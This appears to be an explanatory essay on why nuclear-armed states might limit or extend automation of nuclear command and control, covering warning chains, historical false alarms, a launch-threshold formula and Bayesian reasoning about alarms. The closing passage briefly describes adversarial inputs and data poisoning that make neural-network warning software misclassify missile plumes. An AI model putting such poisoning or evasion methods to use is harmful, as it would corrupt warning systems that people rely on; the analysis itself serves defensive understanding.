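# Why nuclear-armed states might limit or extend the automation of nuclear command and control

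## Nuclear command and control and how much of it is automated

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors, communications and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and carry out the decision. All nine nuclear-armed states have some version of it: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Automation means giving a machine a task in this system that a person did or could do, whether the machine follows fixed rules or has learned from data. Computers have had such tasks since the 1950s. How much more a government will want to automate depends largely on whether it most fears a machine error, an attack that nobody notices in time, the death of its leaders, or an opponent who doubts its threats.

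Most public information about nuclear command and control concerns the United States. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that the American system has more than 200 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space. Russia's system is also vast and, like the American one, dates from the Cold War. China's is much simpler, and with no old hardware to work around, China can adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan keep their systems small and close to their capitals, which allows tight control but leaves a few points whose loss could disable the whole system. The American chain is therefore only one example, and a warning would take a somewhat different path in Moscow or Islamabad.

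### From the sensor to the launch order

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows a hypothetical Russian first strike through the American command-and-control chain. Missiles from another continent may give as little as 15 to 30 minutes' warning. Regional missiles, submarine-launched missiles and hypersonic weapons may give only a few minutes. The study does not give a time for each step, so the President's time to decide can only be inferred as what remains after the other steps.

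Missile detection and tracking are almost entirely automated. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust plume of a rising missile, and ground radars then track the missile. Software converts the raw signals into tracks and filters out what looks like clutter before anyone sees the data.

Algorithms combine the sensor feeds and try to separate real launches from decoys, atmospheric effects and signals planted by hackers, and officers judge whether the result is credible. American procedure calls for agreement between two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar, so that one faulty device should not be able to produce a confirmed attack. This rule delays confirmation, because a ground radar can detect a missile only after it has climbed above the horizon. Hays thinks that a report from the infrared satellites alone might be enough for someone to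 wake the President before radar confirms the attack.

The next step is a series of conference calls over secure networks. They link the President with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for the nuclear forces. The early calls review the warning data. If the evidence of an attack strengthens, a missile attack conference considers possible responses, and a final conference oversees the sending of orders. Each conference follows a script. The participants are all human, but they mostly discuss information that comes from machines.

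In the United States, only the President can decide to use nuclear weapons, and no machine has a formal role in that decision. A military aide carries the briefcase with the war plans, and the President picks an option and proves his identity with codes from a card he carries. Planners have written most of the options in advance and can adapt them during a crisis.

Staff at the command centre turn that choice into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted code. Machines send it simultaneously by satellite, ordinary radio and very low frequency radio, which reaches submerged submarines and can be transmitted by aircraft trailing long antennas. People take over again at the receiving end, where crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act together. On most American weapons, an electronic lock called the permissive action link also blocks arming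 until it receives the right code. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but nobody can recall or disable a land-based missile after launch.

Machines therefore do most of the detection and transmission, while people assess the warnings, decide how to respond and turn the launch keys. This human role is less reassuring than it may sound, because the automated steps come first and a President with a few minutes to decide has no independent way to check for incoming missiles. People later in the process receive an error in those steps as if it were fact.

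### The always/never dilemma and the machines already in place

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and never otherwise. American officials call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) repeats the political scientist Scott Sagan's judgement that no organisation can fully satisfy both. The requirements conflict because a lock that stops a rogue officer can also jam when a legitimate order arrives, and a shortcut that speeds up a legitimate order also speeds up a mistaken one.

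Automation can serve either the "always" or the "never" demand. The permissive action link, a machine that blocks unauthorized use of a weapon, serves "never". Hays points out that its designers meant it to slow the process down, so automation does not always serve to make things faster.

Most of the older automation serves "always", and early warning was automated first. In the 1950s the American air defence network SAGE used large computers to process radar data, track aircraft and guide interceptors to them. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, designed in the mid-1950s, filtered cluttered radar returns automatically because unaided operators could not have kept up. From 1970, Defense Support Program satellites looked for missile plumes, and software distinguished the plumes from the background by their infrared signature. Hays regards this as a precursor of modern pattern recognition.

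Automation then spread to communications. The US Strategic Automated Command and Control System came into service in 1968 to send Emergency Action Messages to the forces. A person had to start the process, but according to Horowitz and colleagues, the message could then go out even if an attack destroyed the command centres. The Soviet Union had its own automated network for broadcasting battle orders. These systems automated the delivery of orders but left the decisions to people, which is probably why they caused so little argument.

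More than forty years ago, the Soviet Union also tried using software to help its leaders interpret a crisis and decide whether to start a war. The KGB developed a computer program, VRYAN, to track the balance of forces with the United States and notify the leadership when only a pre-emptive nuclear strike could stop the Americans from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers supplied the program's inputs, which included no sensor data on missiles in flight.

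After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other from day to day, and the American ones were reportedly pointed at the open ocean. Automation made this change easy to reverse. Horowitz and colleagues, who rely on a 1996 article by the command-and-control specialist Bruce Blair, report that either side could restore the wartime targets of its entire missile force in about ten seconds. Russian missiles launched without a flight plan would reportedly return to their targets in the United States automatically. Because de-targeting could be undone so quickly, leaders could accept it easily, but it gave little protection against an accidental Russian launch. The ten-second figure is thirty years old and second-hand, so it shows what rule-based automation could do in the 1990s but is poor evidence of any country's current procedures.

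### Terms that people run together

All the machines above follow rules that people wrote. Horowitz and colleagues call such systems "first wave" AI, meaning lists of if-then instructions that work well in the situations their designers foresaw but often badly in others. When one misfires, an engineer can at least look for the faulty rule. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead. It can find patterns that nobody could have written down as a rule, but it may also learn something its designers never intended. An opponent can fool it with specially made inputs or tamper with its training data. It also needs enough relevant examples. Missile tests have produced plenty of recorded launches, but no one has data on what reliably precedes a surprise nuclear attack, since there has never been one between nuclear-armed states.

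"Human in the loop," "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop" each describe a single step, but people often apply them to a whole system. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot take the next step until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, it proceeds without supervision. A radar's software may discard a signal with no one watching, while a launch a few steps later may still need two officers. Describing that whole system as having a human in the loop is accurate for the launch but leaves out the unsupervised filtering.

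Automation also differs from pre-delegation, in which a government gives subordinate commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Pre-delegation moves authority from one person to another and needs no computer. The British "letters of last resort" come close to it. Each Prime Minister writes to the captains of the missile submarines, telling them what to do if they lose all contact with home.

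Launch on warning refers to the timing of a launch, after sensors report an attack but before the warheads arrive. People could do every part of it except the sensing. A state could also automate retaliation but have the system wait for nuclear explosions on its own soil, as the partly automated Soviet Perimeter system did, according to former officers. Hays sets out two alternatives to launch on warning: launching after the first detonations, and riding out the whole attack before choosing a response. The United States deliberately does not disclose which of the three it would choose, and its plans contain elements of all of them.

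The temptation to launch early depends on what would survive an attack. A state has a secure second strike if it can retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear attack. When both sides have one, and both know it, the result is mutual assured destruction. First-strike stability is the condition in which neither side has a reason to go first, even in a crisis. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that the balance is stable only if neither side, by attacking first, could destroy the other's ability to strike back. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait to see whether a doubtful warning is real, but one that expects to lose its missiles on the ground, or its leaders in the opening minutes, has a motive to make every step faster. Automation is the obvious way to do that.

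### How far AI had come by late 2026

Two accounts from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In June, Paul Scharre, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They said work had continued in some areas, such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. In September, Isabelle Williams wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already entering the nuclear enterprise to support intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decisions.

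Both accounts can be right, because Scharre and Depp describe the priorities of one department, while Williams refers to everything that feeds into a nuclear decision in any nuclear-armed state, including intelligence tools bought for other purposes. Williams names no deployed system, however, so the claim is hard to check. The best support for it is indirect. The American military used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war with Iran, and an analyst who uses such a tool in a conventional war may well use it on a nuclear-armed opponent.

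*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that early warning remains semi-automated, with people interpreting the data. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce the number of false missile tracks. The software estimates whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using AI to pick out trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Neither effort is evidence that a learned model now processes sensor data before it reaches the President. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command.

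Evidence of AI use is firmer outside the command-and-control chain. In War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after American warheads, describes how scientists used generative AI and 3D printing to design and make Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on its way to a target. The agency also wants AI to improve warhead designs and speed up production. These uses have no bearing on who decides to launch, and the agency's head explicitly makes that distinction. Much of the alarm about "AI in nuclear weapons" comes from ignoring the difference between building weapons and deciding to launch them.

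Planned uses of AI go further than documented ones. In 2025 Strategic Command told Congress that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and keep a person in the loop for the critical steps. The most specific plan is the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a Pentagon request for proposals with a deadline of 24 September 2026. It calls for software that merges radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The software must produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It must also attach a confidence score to each alert, show its reasoning, and operate with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop or fully automatically.

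That last requirement would be startling in a nuclear warning system, but the request does not mention nuclear command. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) connects the request with missile defence, where operators have seconds to decide which of their scarce interceptors to use. However, Saltini and colleagues stress that most parts of the American command system support both nuclear and conventional missions. Specialists call this entanglement. A tool that the Pentagon buys for conventional missile defence could influence a nuclear warning without anyone deciding that it should. This is an inference from the shared equipment; no public document describes such a case.

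Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that advanced AI is already being integrated into nuclear command. Their evidence is Strategic Command's stated intentions and two partnerships, in which OpenAI provided models to the weapons laboratories for research and Anthropic worked with the government to evaluate its Claude model's abilities and risks in the nuclear domain. The stated intentions are some evidence, but the partnerships are weaker evidence because laboratories that design warheads and study proliferation have many uses for a language model that don't involve launch orders.

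The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, from June 2026, makes a bolder case from contracts and commanders' statements. It discusses "left of launch" operations, which try to stop a missile before it leaves the ground, and warns that AI which predicts launches will encourage pre-emptive attacks. Its main example is Rhombus, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. Rhombus's product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 proved accurate. Roughly 7,000 wrong predictions are too many for a system that could trigger an attack, but the total means little without knowing what the software was predicting or how hard the questions were. The contract is real, but its connection to nuclear pre-emption is the magazine's interpretation.

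The public record is even thinner for other countries. Russia opened a National Defense Control Center in Moscow in 2014 to merge information for conventional and nuclear operations, and Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that Moscow was investing in AI partly to handle the data arriving there. Outsiders do not know whether Russian officers now use machine-learning models to judge nuclear warnings. Public evidence indicates that AI had entered peripheral parts of nuclear command by late 2026, but nobody had shown it making or carrying out a launch decision in any country. Because so much of this is secret, that lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring.

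### A forecast from 2019

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green forecast that most nuclear-armed states would probably decline to automate early warning or command any further, because governments know the danger that existing automation already carries. People come to trust a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

They allow two exceptions. A state may combine people and machines more closely to catch false alarms, and a state that fears for its secure second strike may automate more if it believes this would help deter an attacker. They also consider it possible, but less likely, that a government with a high tolerance for risk would adopt automated procedures because it thinks they would help it manage escalation, that is, control how far and how fast a conflict grows.

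The forecast rests on the idea that the less secure a state feels about its arsenal, the more risk it will accept from automation. On this view, the United States gains little from extra speed and has much to lose from an accident, because it expects its forces to survive an attack, whereas for a state with a vulnerable arsenal the benefit of speed outweighs the risk of an accident. The forecast is no more exact than "probably". It is also based on a handful of Cold War cases and on reasoning about incentives, so it is more useful as a list of motives to test than as a prediction to score.

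The American record up to 2026 fits this argument fairly well. As far as anyone can tell, the United States has kept AI out of the critical decisions, and the Northrop Grumman software is an attempt to reduce false alarms. But the United States is only one country, and the one where restraint was most likely under this argument. States that doubt their nuclear forces would survive an attack are harder tests, but they publish the least.

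The paper also dates from December 2019, before large language models came into general use. By automation it mostly means rule-based systems, and it judges machine learning too immature to run high-risk tasks without human control. It expects cautious bureaucracies to adopt machine learning slowly. That reasoning suits a warning radar or a launch network, which a government must choose to buy, test and certify. It suits a general-purpose language model less well. Commercial firms develop these models largely outside government control, as Williams notes, and an intelligence officer can use one to summarise reports or draft an assessment. A state could therefore hold back as the paper expects, automating nothing in its formal chain of command, while language models produced more and more of what its leaders read in a crisis.

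## False alarms, missed attacks and the threshold for acting

The designers of a missile-warning system must decide how much evidence is enough to report an attack. Infrared satellites compare each burst of heat with the recorded signatures of earlier missile launches, but harmless sources in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. With the same data, the designers cannot reduce both false alarms and missed missiles at once. If they require a close match, the software will filter out more of the harmless sources but also miss some real missiles, such as a new type whose plume nobody has recorded. If they accept a looser match, the software will miss fewer missiles but produce more false alarms.

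The United States leaned towards a loose match, which produces more false alarms but misses fewer attacks. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, called this balance "a continuing problem" and counted the resulting conference calls. In 1979, duty officers held 1,544 calls about routine events and 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980, they held 2,159 routine calls and 69 about possible threats, and none of the 147 possible threats across both periods was an attack.

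Designers of a warning system with two sensors must choose whether both sensors have to detect an attack before the system raises the alarm, or only one. The American rule, called dual phenomenology, requires satellites and radar to agree. This reduces false alarms but raises the chance of missing an attack that only one of them detects. Letting either sensor raise the alarm would reduce missed attacks but increase false alarms. The better arrangement depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

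### The threshold rule

Suppose an alarm arrives and a leader thinks the probability of a real attack is p. The leader can launch now or wait. Let F be the loss from launching on a false alarm and so starting a nuclear war by mistake. Let M be the extra loss from waiting when the attack is real, mainly the weapons the attack would destroy before anyone could fire them. Much of the damage from the incoming warheads would occur whatever the leader chose, so M excludes it.

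Launching costs F if the alarm is false, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. Waiting costs M if the attack is real, so its expected loss is p × M. Launching has the lower expected loss only if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold for launching depends only on the ratio of F, the harm of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, to M, the harm of losing weapons by waiting during a real attack. If F = 100 and M = 1, the leader should launch only if the probability of attack exceeds 100/101, or about 99%. If M = 50, the threshold drops to 100/150, or about 67%. It falls below 50% only if the leader thinks M is larger than F.

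A secure second strike keeps M, the harm from missing a real attack, small, so a state that has one can wait before acting on a warning. Horowitz and colleagues apply the same reasoning when they forecast riskier automation in states that doubt their ability to retaliate, since M is large for those states.

Soviet planners reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the Soviet leadership considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but chose to ride out an attack and retaliate afterwards. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and Soviet radars would have detected them too late to leave much time for a decision. In one document, Soviet planners assumed that only about 15% of the mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still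 destroy 80 targets in the United States. Even the loss of 85% of a force means a small M if the survivors can carry out all the retaliation the state wants.

Russia's published doctrine now leaves more room for an early launch. The 2020 version lists reliable data on a ballistic missile attack as grounds for using nuclear weapons, and the 2024 version adds a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that these clauses may serve to keep an attacker guessing and that the basic procedure is unchanged. He infers this from geography and force structure, which have changed little, and Moscow has not confirmed it.

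The rule leaves out deterrence. An early launch cannot prevent an attack that is already under way, but a reputation for launching early might have deterred it. A government could therefore adopt launch on warning to deter an opponent, even if carrying it out after a warning would probably do more harm than good.

The same arithmetic applies to smaller steps. Starting a bomber's engines does little harm if the alarm is false and may save the bomber if it is real. If the harm from acting on a false alarm (F) is 1 and the harm from failing to act on a real one (M) is 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%, so it makes sense to take reversible precautions on very thin evidence. The Soviet procedure included such a step, a "preliminary command" that enabled the launch network to carry orders but did not itself order a launch. However, an opponent may notice these precautions. In 1980, reporters asked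 the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and start one of their own. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an official who would say only that he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards. If one side's alert can trigger the other's, F must include that risk as well as the fuel used.

### From an alarm to a probability

Applying the rule requires a value for p. Sensor data alone cannot provide it, because p also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. Bayes' theorem combines that prior probability with the sensor data. The numbers in the following example are invented.

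Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm per 100,000 hours, or about one every eleven years. If the chance that an attack begins in a given hour is 1 in 10 million in calm times, ten billion such hours would contain 1,000 attacks. The system would detect 990 of them and give about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms (990 of 100,990) would be real.

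In a crisis so severe that the hourly chance of attack is 1 in 1,000, a million hours would contain 1,000 attacks and 990 detections, but only about ten false alarms. The same alarm would then mean about a 99% chance of attack. The table adds an intermediate case and two better systems.

| Chance that an attack begins in a given hour | One false alarm per 100,000 hours | One per 1 million hours | One per 10 million hours |
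|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

Making false alarms ten times rarer would raise the probability that an alarm in calm times is real to only about 9%, far below either of the launch thresholds worked out above. Raising it to 99% would require no more than one false alarm per billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years, and nobody could test whether a system met that standard. It is therefore right to doubt an alarm in calm times, even if the system is excellent.

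In the crisis, a state with M = 50 would be well past its 67% threshold and would launch. If the alarm were false, the state would cause a catastrophe despite having followed the rule correctly. A state with M = 1 would be almost exactly at its threshold. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only a belief with no data behind it, and a frightened leader could easily set it too high.

A second sensor is most useful here. If a ground radar that would detect 99% of real attacks shows nothing, the crisis odds of 99 to 1 in favour of an attack fall to about even, which is below every threshold in the example. This calculation holds only if the two sensors fail independently. If one computer processes both feeds, a single fault can corrupt both.

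### Five alarms that people dismissed

On 5 October 1960 a new radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon and signalled a massive Soviet attack to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the stated certainty as 99.9%. NORAD went to its highest alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. According to *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, on the popular-history site Today I Found Out, a senior NORAD officer named Slemon then asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, so Slemon reasoned that the Soviets would hardly bomb their own leader and called off the alert.

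If that story is accurate, Slemon was correcting the prior, the chance of an attack before any alarm. The 99.9% figure cannot have been a sensible value of p, because it was calculated without information about Khrushchev's travels or anything else in world politics. At most, it measured how closely the radar echoes resembled those from missiles.

The alarm of 9 November 1979 was much more convincing. Software that simulated a Soviet attack, meant for testing NORAD's computers, got into the live warning display. Screens at four command centres showed what the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes as an unmistakable all-out attack. Officers could check the display because the satellites and some of the radars also sent them data directly, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter in a memo included in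 *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them showed none. Officers noticed such anomalies within a minute and, Brown wrote, judged the attack false in under six. Ten fighters had taken off by then, and the President's emergency command plane also took off without him.

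NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, the National Security Archive reports, and had not got the money.

The fault behind the false alarms of June 1980 was cruder. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Pavel Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the events minute by minute. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and the land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared and then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. A display at the Pentagon later showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

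NORAD continuously tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip was replacing some of the zeros with 2s, and NORAD's staff could not see the outgoing messages. Hart and Goldwater write that within minutes staff at all the command posts disbelieved the screens, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers made no sense as an attack, and the numbers differed between posts.

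The alert still lasted 33 minutes. Well after everyone had stopped believing the data, the Pentagon's duty officer called a more senior conference, which caused the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. Hart and Goldwater say the conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous and thinks the officers were working through checklists that had no procedure for equipment they did not trust. Three days later, NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missile warnings recurred, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again.

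On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he thought the United States would open a nuclear war with a barrage rather than five missiles, he had doubts about the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. The size of the attack was his best argument. The lack of a radar signal was weaker evidence than it might seem, because the radars would have picked up real missiles only minutes later.

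On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket that American and Norwegian scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects the Western and Russian accounts. The rocket flew like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Petrov's reasoning would have ruled out an attack by a lone missile, but Russian officers had long feared that an attack might begin with one high-altitude explosion to blind their radars. The scientists had notified more than 30 countries, including Russia, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm ended within minutes, once the crews saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

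In these cases people rejected the alarm using information it did not contain, such as a leader's whereabouts, a second sensor's readings or their expectations of what a real attack would look like. Those expectations can also mislead people.

### How close they came

Hart and Goldwater deny that the United States was near nuclear war in June 1980. They argue that the system as a whole worked because people caught the machines' error. Brown had told Carter much the same about 1979, and added that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists disagrees, and says missile crews were on heightened alert and bomber crews were at their planes that night. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive collection, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes.

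Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA, recounts in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the President when a third call cancelled the alarm. Gates's account is second-hand, as he heard the story from Brzezinski. Brown was answering for a system in his own department.

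Podvig's description of Soviet procedure casts doubt on the standard account that Petrov prevented a nuclear war in 1983. An alarm would have gone to the General Staff and then to a call among the top leaders, who could have issued the preliminary command. A launch would normally have had to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. On this reading, if Petrov had confirmed the attack, the worst outcome would probably have been a dangerous alert. The argument is strong, but it holds only if frightened people would have followed the procedure in the autumn of 1983, when relations with Washington were extremely tense.

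Accounts of the 1995 alert differ widely. A former CIA official called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", but Podvig told Russia Matters he would give it 3 out of 10. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Podvig thinks it quite plausible that officials staged that scene for Yeltsin a day later. According to a history page from EUCOM, the US European Command, Russian submarine commanders were ordered to prepare for retaliation, but a former Russian diplomat heard that the alert never reached the crews at missile bases. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* notes that Moscow has never officially disclosed the details. The Kremlin also had a motive to exaggerate during the embarrassing war in Chechnya, because the story reminded the West that Russia was still a nuclear power.

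A larger difficulty is that historians can study only the alarms that ended well, since a nuclear war might have left nobody to write about the others. Even without this bias, five good outcomes are weak evidence that the risk was low. If each of the five alarms had carried a 45% chance of ending in a launch, all five would still have ended safely about one time in twenty. Nobody believes the chance was that high, but the reasons for thinking it was lower come from the details of each case rather than the number of safe outcomes.

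The count of false alarms is also incomplete. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false messages from its own computers, and its staff could only estimate that there were two or three a year. Almost no documents on Soviet incidents exist, though Podvig is fairly confident that the worst ones are known from memoirs and interviews.

According to the National Security Archive's summary, Scott Sagan argues that officers might have reacted more sharply if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in an exercise, and one of them looked threatening enough for the Americans to call a threat conference. If the chip had failed during that exercise, the sensors would have detected real missiles, whereas they detected none during the actual false alarm.

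The historical record provides some evidence about false alarms. It provides no direct evidence of how often a warning system would miss a real attack, because no nuclear-armed state has launched a nuclear attack on another. Planners who worry mainly about missed attacks therefore have to rely on theory and exercises.

### Chinese and American fears of error

Some planners worry mainly about missed attacks. Saalman's 2018 article, *Fear of False Negatives*, reviewed 904 Chinese-language writings on AI and autonomy in military systems, most of them technical. According to Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, the review found that missed attacks were the Chinese authors' chief concern, in contrast with American military analysts.

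The threshold rule could explain this difference. China long kept a small arsenal and had reason to doubt that enough of it would survive an American strike, so its M was large. The United States has a small M because of its submarines, so it can give more weight to F. If this is right, the difference comes more from the two countries' forces than from their attitudes to machines, and it should shrink if China grows more confident in its second strike.

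Richter and Tom find that some later Chinese sources stress speed while others address the risk of false alarms. A Chinese military textbook from 2020 treats rapid response and high alert as requirements for land-based missiles and hardly mentions false alarms. In 2025 a publication of China's National Defense University praised a Rocket Force research director for removing security measures that slowed down command and control. But an expert writing in the military's newspaper in 2021 used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. In 2024 a retired senior colonel, Zhou Bo, warned that higher readiness among the major powers would produce more false alarms. Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have published studies on the causes and suppression of false alarms in infrared satellites.

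Chinese experts do consider false alarms, but Richter and Tom argue that they look for technical fixes and avoid procedural ones that would add delay. Richter and Tom worry most about data fusion, in which machine learning combines the readings of many sensors into one assessment. Fusion is faster and handles noise better, but officers who see only the combined assessment may be unable to tell whether a satellite and a radar each detected the missile independently. They would then lose the check that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Richter and Tom think China probably has no firm requirement for two independent sensors, but admit that outsiders cannot be sure.

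Papers on AI for missile detection may not reflect what commanders or the Politburo think, because the engineers who write them naturally focus on detecting missiles. American officials have not always put false alarms first, either. In their inquiry into the false alarms of June 1980, Hart and Goldwater also worried about missing an attack. They asked whether the command posts, which were so good at spotting bad data, could have coped with a real attack that began with bad data.

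### Leaders who do not calculate

People who see missiles on their screens do not calculate expected losses. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) quotes an interview in which Petrov said, "I had a funny feeling in my gut." Chatham House, a London think tank, draws on the work of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to suggest that one interpretation may have come to Petrov's mind and kept him from considering others, so that he never noticed how ambiguous the data were.

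Neither Brzezinski nor his military assistant, William Odom, was comparing F with M when warned of missile attacks in 1979. At four in the morning on 3 October, Odom took a call about a missile launched off the coast of Oregon. A radar had in fact picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) records that the experience made Odom "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". During another alarm a month later, by Gates's account, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, wanted only confirmation, and let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour.

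The objection correctly describes a crisis, but officials do much of the weighing years earlier, when they write the procedures. Until June 1980, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, so the threshold for starting their engines was close to zero. Afterwards, the command told him to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds first, under most conditions. That raised the threshold without requiring him to calculate it during an alert. The Soviet choice to ride out an attack was also deliberate, and its designers set a target that an unauthorised launch should be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

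Procedures can preserve planners' assumptions about the likelihood of attack, whether or not those assumptions are right. Podvig observes that if planners assume an attack could come at any minute, that assumption will dominate both the checklists and the judgement of the people using them. In the terms of the Bayes example, the rules for ordinary days are then based on the odds of attack in a crisis.

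A machine with authority to act would need both a threshold and an estimate of how likely an attack was that day. In the invented example, this estimate rose by a factor of 10,000 between calm and crisis. No satellite or radar measures it. Slemon got a rough idea by asking about Khrushchev, but somebody would have to enter the figure into an automated system in advance and keep it up to date, probably under the same pressure and fears that automation was supposed to keep out of the decision.

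## Automation bias and other known failures as reasons for restraint

Officers ended the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 by refusing to believe a machine. The case for restraint begins with the worry that the next officers might believe it. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

- Automated systems sometimes fail in ways that their designers did not foresee.
- The people who use these systems trust them too much to catch every failure.
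- Nobody can undo a nuclear launch.
- Governments know all this.
- Governments therefore hold back from automating nuclear command much further.

The claim that automation bias and other known failures will lead states to limit automation is a prediction about governments, so facts about machines and their operators cannot establish it on their own. Governments must also know about the failures and act on that knowledge, and this part of the argument has the weakest evidence. A government could accept every premise and still automate because it feared a missed attack or the death of its leaders more than it feared these failures.

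### Failures that designers do not foresee

Developers can use missile tests to train warning software to recognize a single launch, but not an attack with hundreds of missiles, decoys and jamming. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) points out that developers would have to train such software on simulated attacks.

A simulation contains only what its designers thought of. Petrov expected an American attack to open with a barrage, while Russian officers in 1995 feared one that opened with a single missile. A developer who shared Petrov's view could train software to dismiss the attack that the Russian officers feared. More tests built on the same assumption would not reveal the mistake. If software handles 3,000 independent test cases without an error, its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but only for attacks that resemble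 the simulated ones.

An opponent can also cause failures on purpose. Horowitz and colleagues describe adversarial inputs, signals that an attacker has adjusted until a neural network misclassifies them. The network may assign high confidence to its wrong answer. Developers can train a network to resist some of these inputs, but in 2019 nobody knew how to remove the weakness. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training examples instead, so that the network learns, for example, that a certain kind of missile plume is harmless.

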